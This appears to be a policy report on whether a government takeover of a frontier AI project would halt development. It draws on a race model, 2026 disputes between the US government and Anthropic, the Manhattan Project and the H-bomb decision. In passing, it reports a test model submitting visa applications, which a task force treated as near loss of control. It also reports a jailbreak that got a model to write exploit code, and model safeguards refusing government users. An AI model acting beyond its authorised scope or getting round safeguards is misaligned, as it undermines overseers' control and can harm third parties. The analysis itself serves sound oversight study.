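The table uses their formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, but it can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than taking risks. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

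Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When they know every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it takes few precautions if the next team is close behind. Its safety level equals the capability gap between the two teams divided by *e*. Governments that spy on each other's projects could therefore make a close race more dangerous.

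Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which would also pool their computing power, and building trust between them. A takeover might merge teams but damage trust. Suppose it reduced five teams to two and raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, because companies that had competed for customers now worked for hostile states. If everyone's capabilities were known, the chance of disaster would fall only from 45% to 42%.

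The same formulas show why halting only the leader could be dangerous. Suppose that three teams have capabilities of 1.8, 1.0 and 0.9, that they all know this, and that enmity is 1. The leader is 0.8 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If a government halts the leader, the second team leads the third by only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. Halting the second team instead would lower the chance from 20% to 10%. Officials in charge of the leading project might accept this argument too readily because it favors continuing their own project.

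The game is too simple to predict real risks. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every pair of teams the same level of enmity and left out uncertainty about how safe each team's work was. They also assumed that teams can win by taking fewer precautions. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If careless work causes setbacks like these, some precautions may save time, and teams would have less reason to abandon them.

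The teams' capabilities are also independent in the game, so halting the leader does not slow the others, though real followers that rely on distillation might slow down. Most importantly for a takeover, the teams cannot agree to stop and one of them always finishes, so *q* in the earlier decision rule is always 1. The game can therefore show how dangerous it might be to halt one project while the others continue, but it leaves out the regulations and agreements a government might use to stop the others.

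## What has the US government done so far when it forced an AI company's hand?

In 2026 the US government twice put heavy legal pressure on Anthropic. The Pentagon punished the company for keeping two limits on military use of its models. A few months later, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. Anthropic's managers still decided what to research and train, so neither episode was a takeover. The episodes show which powers American officials used first against a frontier AI project and what they wanted from it.

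### The dispute over military use

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a close relationship before the dispute. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

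In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every limit and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

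According to the radio station WFMD, a Pentagon spokesman said that the department had no interest in the two uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon mainly objected to a private company deciding the matter. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on February 24, 2026, that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold a veto over it.

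Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat came closer to a takeover because the government would have directed the company's work, though only its work for the government.

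Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. Yet the government also insisted that Anthropic keep supplying the product it was banning as a danger. Trump and Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase Claude out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime.

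Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the official reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had asked for a role in approving operations, had become hostile in the press, and had questioned the use of Claude in an ongoing operation.

The evidence for sabotage was thin. Once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the government did not dispute this in the California case. The "approval role" was an offer to consider exceptions to the two limits if officials called the company at the time. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

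Anthropic could not switch off a copy of its model that the Pentagon was already running, even if it decided the model was too dangerous to use. This matters for takeovers too, because only the government could switch that copy off.

### The NSA used Mythos anyway

In April, while the Pentagon was defending the ban in court, one of its own agencies was using Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos Preview. Two people cited in Axios' *Scoop* said the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, had access to it. One of them said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations because it was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems.

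How the NSA used Mythos is unclear, but other organisations mostly used it to search their own systems for weaknesses. A government that wanted to halt AI development might still allow such defensive work. But officials who had called Anthropic an unacceptable risk made an exception within weeks, once the company had a model they badly wanted. That fits the expectation that security agencies would resist losing access to the best model available.

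### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Anthropic (2026) explains this in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the history of the Washington case.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
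| First ruling | March 26: judge suspends the designation | April 8: court refuses to suspend it |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against the company for criticising it. She also found that officials had given Anthropic no fair chance to respond beforehand and had used the law well beyond its purpose. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and argued only that it could not trust the company. Judge Lin cited Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage, since they would be unlikely to consider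 a company essential if they expected it to attack them.

She gave Anthropic only part of what it wanted. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, and she rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown it clearly enough.

The Washington court was more deferential. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also decided that Hegseth had acted over a contract term he considered essential, not over Anthropic's political views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

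In the California case, Judge Lin had looked at one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem, so the refusal is poor evidence of sabotage. It is better evidence for a weaker complaint. After the ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military cannot plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it does not explain why a company that sells boots to the military should have to stop using Claude.

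For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but the California ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans. As of November 20, the full Washington court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. Anthropic argues in its petition that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

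These cases suggest that judges would be reluctant to interfere with a takeover the president justified on national security grounds. In April the Washington court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. It would probably be at least as reluctant during an AI emergency, whether the government wanted to close the project or run it. Courts are also slow. Judge Lin suspended the designation after about a month, but her final ruling came six months after Trump's order, and an intelligence explosion might be over by then.

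The dispute did not stop Anthropic from developing new models. The company announced Mythos on April 7, five weeks after the designation. It told the California court that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if the bans came back into force. A loss of that size might eventually have left it with less to spend on training. But the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models in more ways, and had not asked the company to build less.

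### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, refused most requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer of these restrictions and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that put both models under export controls. Such controls usually restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. This letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and it took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities that evening, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American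 use of export controls for this kind of purpose.

The letter contained no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that another company had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had not paused the release when the administration asked it to. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

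The other company was Amazon, whose researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew models for such minor failings, no frontier developer could release anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and open procedure for doing so.

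Anthropic had the stronger argument about Amazon's report, because removing Fable could not keep people from a skill they could get from Haiku. But officials also had a broader worry, independent of that one jailbreak, that their own networks were not ready for models this capable. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An official later said Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an authorised security test. Even a test like that would give a government good reason to want a few more weeks for repairs.

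### Who lost access

Anthropic said that Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people, all of whom lost it that evening. The rule on foreign nationals may have mattered more for the speed of development. The leading American AI companies recruit many of their researchers abroad, so the order probably kept a large part of Anthropic's research staff from using its best model, even if some of those recruits had become citizens. The affected staff could still use the older Opus 4.8, so the loss was probably modest over 18 days. Over a year it could have slowed the company noticeably, although nobody in the government is known to have intended that.

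Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some NSA analysts also lost access to Mythos 5, as did the agency's security testers, because the testers depended on Anthropic's programme for trusted organisations. The agency may still have been able to use earlier versions. This is the best evidence in either episode that a US government will give up a valuable model when it is worried enough, though it did so only briefly and perhaps without planning to.

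The effects spread to OpenAI, which had received no such order. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the administration's request, first released its GPT-5.6 model only to government-approved partners. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had an obvious reason to agree.

### How the order ended

The government eased its controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

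Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, at the cost of blocking more harmless programming work. The company also made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before release.
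- It would tell the government promptly about serious jailbreaks and misuse.
- It would assign staff and a significant amount of computing power to joint research and government testing.
- It would help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

These terms gave the government more knowledge of Anthropic's work and a closer connection to it. Officials who wanted to halt a dangerous project would need that knowledge to recognise the danger before the model came out. But the terms also let security agencies see what a new model can do before almost anyone else, and some of them may want the next one soon.

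No training run is known to have stopped because of the order. As Anthropic described it, the order restricted who could use two finished models, and the company remained free to train others. Anthropic's *Newsroom* announced a new model, Sonnet 5, at about the time Fable returned, but the company must have done much of the training before June 12, so that release is weak evidence that development continued. Development clearly did continue, because Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2 (*Claude Fable 5.2*). These models might have come a little sooner without the order.

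### Did officials want to stop anything?

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude with fewer restrictions, and the Commerce Department wanted fewer people to use Fable and Mythos for a few weeks. No official is known to have asked Anthropic in either case to stop making its models more capable. An administration official told Axios in June that Trump did not want to damage the AI companies and hoped they would keep innovating.

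The June order still offers some encouragement to people who hope a takeover would end in a halt. The government acted within days of the release, and Anthropic complied the same evening, at great cost and despite protesting that the order was a mistake. If officials ordered a halt to a training run, a company might obey just as quickly. Compliance would be harder to check, though, because a training run can continue out of sight, whereas outsiders notice at once when a public model disappears.

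Both episodes are limited evidence about takeovers. They involved one company and one administration, which were already on bad terms, and Judge Lin found that the first was retaliation. The danger in June was also that people might misuse a model, which the government could reduce by repairing its networks and improving the safeguards. If AI development itself had gone out of control, there might be no such fix, and officials might be more willing to stop the work, but nothing in 2026 tested whether they would be.

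### The Super Intelligence Force

The government next created a permanent channel for finding out what the companies were doing. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials, adopted its charter on October 15, 2026. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of the subjects. It did not discuss new laws or rules.

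The task force's first case, in which a test model at Anthropic submitted visa applications, was closer to a loss of control than anything in the June dispute. The four officials warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of such incidents or inadequate efforts to correct them. They expected the companies to find the fault, fix it and keep working. That was a reasonable response to unwanted visa applications, but it leaves open what the task force would do about a fault that a company could not fix.

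One of the four is Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic in March and is now building the system through which companies will report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Officials can now threaten companies with another order like the one in June. In October, Michael said the government would use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

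Michael's two roles could conflict. He will be among the first to hear that a model has become dangerous, but he also works for a department that fought Anthropic for fuller use of its models. He might take a warning more seriously because his department relies on the technology, or he might equally look for a solution that lets the Pentagon keep using it. Bills now before Congress would give some of this work to a new regulator instead.

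### Would owning shares change the government's choice?

Talk of government stakes in AI companies has so far led to less than either dispute with Anthropic. But if the government owned half of each of the biggest firms, as Senator Sanders proposes, it would have more to lose by stopping a project.

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a public fund that owned half the company would have held about $480 billion in stock. The June order came as Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Bove notes that investors would have to consider the risk of the government switching off its models again. If such an order reduced the company's value by 10%, the fund would lose about $48 billion. A lasting halt to development could cost the fund far more, and the losses would reach everyone who expected a dividend.

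Public directors could use their board votes to press for caution. But the government took Fable away from hundreds of millions of people without owning any shares in Anthropic, and owning half the company would have given it a reason to hesitate.

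## Why did the Manhattan Project continue after Germany was out of the race?

People who fear that a government would seize a dangerous AI project and keep it running often have the Manhattan Project in mind. The project, which built the first atomic bombs, was an American programme that began because physicists thought Germany might build one first. By the end of 1944 the officials in charge knew that Germany would not, but they continued the work. Eight months later the United States dropped two of the bombs on Japan, which American intelligence had never considered capable of building one.

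### Fear of a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms could split. According to HistoryNet, Germany started uranium research two years before the United States and quickly repaired a Norwegian heavy water plant after Allied attacks. Heavy water is a material used in some reactors. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate in physics. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* cites his work for the Nazis as a reason the Americans kept worrying.

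The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Popp, de Klerk and Reed compared the German effort with the costs, staff and facilities of the Manhattan Project. They concluded that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started an aggressive, coordinated project by about mid-1940, but Germany never started one. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws lessons for AI from the period, dates Hitler's decision against a bomb programme to June 1942. General Leslie Groves took charge of the American project that September, so Germany had dropped out before the Americans built any of their main factories.

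The Americans did not know that Germany was out of the race. Preston (2017), in a student thesis, argues that uncertainty and fear of the worst case drove the Allies to build the bomb. British intelligence had a clue in summer 1942, when a Norwegian source reported that the heavy water was going to only two addresses, one of them purely academic. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) suggests that sharing such information might have prevented the atomic age. That seems too strong, since two addresses could not rule out a secret project elsewhere. But good news about Germany would have been most likely to stop the project in 1942, when there was little to abandon.

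The project grew quickly. The first federal grant for uranium research, in 1940, was $6,000. In December 1942 the project's leaders decided to build three major plants, each using a different method, because they expected at least one method to fail, but all three worked well enough to keep. By April 1945 the project employed about 92,000 people at its three main sites and had spent almost $1.5 billion, according to *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945).

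### What the Alsos mission found in Strasbourg

In 1943 the government also put Groves in charge of finding out what foreign atomic scientists were doing. He relied mainly on Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe. Houghton (2013) tells its history in *The Principal Uncertainty*. The army officer Boris Pash commanded the mission, and the physicist Samuel Goudsmit was its chief scientist. Goudsmit suited Groves partly because he knew nothing about the progress of the American bomb and so could not reveal it if the Germans captured him.

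On November 25, 1944, Pash entered Strasbourg, where the Germans had put several leading physicists on the university staff. His targets seemed to have fled, but the next day he found six German scientists at the city's hospital, disguised as medical staff. They told him almost nothing, but the papers in their offices, laboratories and homes were much more useful.

Goudsmit arrived on December 3 and helped go through them. As late as August 1944, the Germans had only recently begun work on a reactor. They had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had managed in December 1942, and had not separated any significant amount of the uranium needed for a bomb. Goudsmit judged that they were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

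Later that month an American agent, Moe Berg, provided further reassurance. He attended Heisenberg's lecture in Zurich with a pistol and orders to kill him if the Germans seemed close to a bomb. Berg walked back with Heisenberg after dinner and decided that there was no need to kill him.

### Who was told, and what changed

Goudsmit and Pash took the news straight to Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime scientific research and was then in France. General Walter Bedell Smith, chief of staff to the Allied commander, Dwight Eisenhower, had asked whether Eisenhower should speed up his attack and accept more casualties to finish the war before Germany could use an atomic bomb. Bush told Smith the news and said Eisenhower could take another couple of years if he needed to.

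Groves had not seen the papers himself but trusted the people who had. In March 1945 he wrote to the head of army intelligence, Clayton Bissell, that the findings tended to confirm that the Germans "are now behind us". That was a cautious description, since the German project had barely started.

The discovery reached the right people, and Bush was willing to give military advice based on it, but it had no comparable effect on the bomb project. In December, the same month that Goudsmit studied the Strasbourg papers, the army formally activated the bomber group that would drop the bombs on Japan.

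Even the Alsos mission continued. Groves's chief intelligence aide, Robert Furman, had written in September that he would close the mission's atomic work once it was clear that Germany had made no progress. Goudsmit wrote to his wife that he might be home around Christmas. Instead, the mission got more staff and, for the first time, its own equipment.

Houghton explains that the Alsos mission's main purpose had become keeping German scientists, uranium and laboratories away from the Soviet Union, although some officials also wanted to remove any remaining doubt about Germany. Groves arranged for 612 American bombers to destroy a uranium plant at Oranienburg in March 1945 because the Soviet army would reach it before Alsos could. The air force bombed the German army headquarters at Zossen at the same time to disguise the reason for the Oranienburg raid.

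### From Germany's surrender to Hiroshima

President Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945, and his successor, Harry Truman, knew almost nothing about the bomb. Groves wrote a memorandum to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, on April 23, two days before the two men briefed Truman. He reported that Germany could no longer use an atomic bomb in the war and that there was no known prospect of Japan developing one. He did not ask whether the United States still needed its own. He gave a schedule for producing bombs and called for "continuous, vigorous and extensive research" afterwards, including work on better bombs.

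Germany surrendered on May 7. That month Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists, to advise on the bomb and on atomic policy after the war. On June 1 it recommended using the bomb on a Japanese war plant surrounded by workers' homes, as soon as possible and without warning. Over lunch the day before, some members had briefly discussed a harmless demonstration. The committee was not asked to consider ending the project, and it discussed keeping the plants intact and building up a stockpile.

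The project tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on July 16. An order of July 25 directed the air force to drop the first bomb on one of four Japanese cities after about August 3, and more bombs as they became ready. The air force bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9 under this order, so nobody had to make a new decision about the second city.

On August 10 Truman forbade any further atomic bombing without his express authority. He could stop the use of the bombs that quickly because he commanded the forces that would drop them, but he did not stop the project from making more. A 1943 agreement had also required Britain's consent before the United States could use the bomb on a third country, and Britain gave it in July 1945. Nobody outside the American government had a similar veto over development.

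### Why nobody stopped it

The war with Japan is the simplest explanation. American officials expected a long and bloody invasion, and a weapon that might prevent it was worth having whatever Germany was doing. Groves wrote in April 1945 that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". He had an obvious reason to say so once Germany was nearly beaten, but in May 1943 the committee overseeing the project had already favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as the first target.

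The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, gives a more convincing account. He argues that the project's goal shifted gradually from deterring a German bomb to striking first with an American one. Both accounts could be true. The planners could have had Japan in mind as a target while many of the scientists were working out of fear of Germany, so the project would still have had a purpose when that fear ended.

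Money was another reason to continue. The table gives Groves's April 1945 figures in millions of dollars. The April to June row is the difference between two of his totals.

| | Construction | Operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent by March 31, 1945 | 1,148 | 345 | 1,493 |
| Expected, April to June 1945 | 317 | 140 | 457 |
| Expected, July 1945 to June 1946 | 195 | 697 | 892 |

Groves expected the first usable bomb around August 1. On these figures, the project had spent about three-quarters of the money needed to build it. Stopping would not have recovered that money, most of which had gone into buildings and machinery. The remaining cost was small compared with what a working bomb might do, which was a sensible argument for finishing.

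Officials also feared being blamed for wasting money, which was a less respectable reason to continue. James Byrnes, who ran the wartime economic mobilisation, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that the project would face a harsh investigation if it failed after costing nearly $2 billion. Officials could defend the spending if the bomb helped win the war, but it would look like a waste if they abandoned the project just before it produced anything. It is hard to tell how much this influenced any particular decision, since few officials would have written it down as their reason.

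Groves had unusual control over both the project and the evidence about whether it was still necessary. He oversaw the bomb's construction, directed the intelligence on Germany, served as executive officer of the committee that set the project's military policy, and wrote the briefing for Stimson. There is no sign that he hid the Strasbourg findings. But the people who reported them to him had no authority to reconsider the project, and he had spent more than two years trying to finish it.

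Officials expected the bomb to give them influence over the Soviet Union, which was a reason to continue that would outlast the war. John Lansdale, who ran the project's security, later said that American intelligence had regarded Russia as an enemy from the beginning. Groves told Stimson that the United States would be much safer if it stayed ahead in atomic weapons. In May, Stimson called the bomb a "master card" in his diary, thinking of the coming negotiations with Stalin. Historians disagree about how much such hopes affected the decision to bomb Japan, but the hopes help explain why the project did not end when Japan surrendered. Many scientists went home and the work slowed, but the United States kept making bombs and tested two more in the Pacific in 1946.

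Finally, nobody had to decide whether to continue the project. The money, contracts and orders were already in place, so work could go on without new approval, while stopping it would have required someone to propose that and persuade the president. Byrnes suggested having outside scientists review whether the bomb would work. That might have prompted a decision about continuing, although the review would not have covered whether the country still needed the bomb. Stimson reassured Roosevelt by showing him how eminent the project's own scientists were, and nothing came of the proposal.

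In his memoirs, Groves described Truman's part as "a decision not to upset the existing plans". A few scientists objected, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but none of them had the power to stop the work.

### The hydrogen bomb

American leaders faced an explicit choice over the hydrogen bomb, which they had not in 1944. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, almost four years before the earliest probable date in American estimates, according to Houghton. Some scientists and officials responded by urging an all-out effort to build the "Super", a bomb that would use an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the atomic programme from the army, told Truman that such a bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

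The commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, met on October 29 and 30 under Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. All eight members present opposed a crash programme. In the *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (1949), the majority wrote that the extreme dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further in a separate statement. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge not to build it. They thought other countries could probably detect a test, even without inspectors.

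These advisers did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, the General Advisory Committee complained that the country might not be producing enough material for ordinary atomic bombs. The majority argued that even if the Soviets built a Super and used it, the United States could retaliate with its large stockpile of atomic bombs. In the earlier decision rule, this amounts to saying that *L*, the loss if a rival finishes safely, was small, so even a high chance of a Soviet Super did not justify racing to build one.

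Three of the five commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed going ahead, and the other two, Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean, supported it. They told Truman in a memorandum, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that the commission could not finally resolve the question. Truman then asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence to advise him, while military leaders and members of Congress pressed for the bomb.

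The three men met Truman on January 31, 1950. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, later recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. Truman announced the same day that he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, which made a disputed new commitment sound like a continuation of existing work.

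In August 1950, seven months after the announcement, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* reported that it was still impossible to say whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible or made economic sense. The laboratory found a workable design the next year and tested a hydrogen device in November 1952.

Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) concluded that the advisers had been basically right. York had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which helped design hydrogen bombs, so he had little obvious bias against the weapon. He also showed that the Soviet Union gave its programme high priority at about the same time as the United States did, so American restraint might not have prevented a Soviet bomb. The advisers' case depended on whether the United States could safely wait.

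The hydrogen bomb episode suggests that a formal decision point would not be enough to halt a seized AI project. The bomb had one, but the government's chosen experts, who unanimously opposed it, could only advise. A majority of the commission also opposed the bomb but left the decision to the president. If the law had required the commission's consent, the majority could have blocked the crash programme, at least until Truman replaced some members or Congress changed the law.

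### How good is the comparison?

Americans discussing AI now very often compare it to nuclear weapons. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are steering AI policy off course, and that people have paid too little attention to how AI and nuclear weapons differ in command, safety, and the idea of a Manhattan Project itself. She wants the US government to have time and space to deal with threats from advanced AI, which a race would make harder.

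Gibbons compares an American president, who can order a nuclear attack alone, with the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a powerful model. She points out that the decisions differ because a released model does its harm later, when other people misuse it. She still finds the analogy useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. A takeover could leave that problem unsolved if it only moved the decision from a chief executive to a president.

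The comparison is also limited in a more basic way because the American government founded the Manhattan Project to build a bomb and never promised to stop. Its history shows that a state programme can outlive its original reason, but it is not direct evidence of what officials would do after seizing a project in order to halt it. Unlike Groves, those officials would have public statements, and perhaps a law, committing them to a halt. The 1940s evidence is therefore most useful for judging what might happen if officials seized a project without making such a commitment, or had a second use for it once the first reason was gone.

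Unlike the atomic bomb or the moon landings, AI also has no natural finishing line, as Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues. Officials could always want one more model, but this does not necessarily make an AI project harder to halt than the atomic programme, which carried on after reaching its finishing line. An AI project also gives officials more occasions to stop, because each large training run is a separate commitment of chips and electricity. A law could require fresh approval for each run, although this would achieve less in an intelligence explosion.

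Private money makes AI harder to stop than the bomb was. Tooze (2026) notes in *Against historic normalization* that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash, whereas so much investment now depends on AI that stopping it might. This objection is strongest against halting the whole industry, because if a government closed only one company, its competitors might gain customers and their shares might rise.

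Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds that the reasons the atomic scientists gave for continuing sound very much like those AI developers give today. He thinks it extremely likely that someone will build superintelligent AI if it is possible. The resemblance is a good reason to be sceptical of a developer who claims to continue only because of a rival. It is weaker evidence about what a government would do, because developers chose this work, while the officials who took over might have no attachment to it.

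The officials who ran the Manhattan Project saw the bomb mainly as a danger to other countries, and they thought having more bombs made their own country safer. An AI project that had gone out of control would threaten everyone, including the officials in charge of it. That might make them far more willing to stop than Groves or Truman was, provided they believed the danger was real. They would probably have to judge that from reports by the people running the project.

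## When have states cancelled large technology programmes of their own?

Governments sometimes stop large technology programmes, even ones that work. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons, which the army had spent more than 25 years developing. Other leaders and legislatures have ended work on a nuclear-powered aircraft, a supersonic airliner and a giant particle collider, and both Sweden and South Africa abandoned the atomic bomb. So a state programme need not outlive its purpose as the Manhattan Project did. But most of these programmes lacked something that a leading AI project would probably have, such as technical success or a powerful customer.

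### Nixon gives up biological weapons

The army started its biological programme during the Second World War. By the late 1960s it could turn several diseases into weapons, including anthrax, which often kills, and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which mostly leaves people too ill to fight. The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker writes in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that secret field trials had shown such weapons could kill on a huge scale.

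Much of the public anger that led to the decision was about chemicals. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah, almost certainly because of a nerve gas test. Critics at home and abroad also attacked the American use of herbicides in Vietnam, and Tucker thinks this criticism probably influenced Nixon.

Melvin Laird, the US defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in spring 1969, and the White House ordered one in May. Officials from several departments drew up the options, while the president's science advisers did a separate study. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who knew national security adviser Henry Kissinger from Harvard, sent Kissinger papers arguing that the country should give up germ warfare altogether.

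The military argument against biological weapons was strong. Wind and weather made their effects hard to predict, and victims took days to fall ill, so commanders could not rely on them. An infectious disease might also spread to American troops or to civilians far away. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter that he would use them to respond to one.

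Biological weapons were also cheap, so American research might help poorer countries acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb". Tucker finds it plausible that this fear influenced American planners. In his view, Nixon wanted other countries to conclude that the weapons had little military use, which was misleading given the field trials.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep offensive biological weapons, but Laird, their civilian superior, disagreed. The services had little at stake because none of them had built its main war plans around these weapons, and the Joint Chiefs put up little resistance before losing the argument.

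Nixon's National Security Council discussed the options on November 18, and he announced his decision a week later. He renounced all biological warfare, limited research to defence and told the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks. He warned that the weapons could have uncontrollable consequences and might cause global epidemics. The process took six months and required no vote in Congress.

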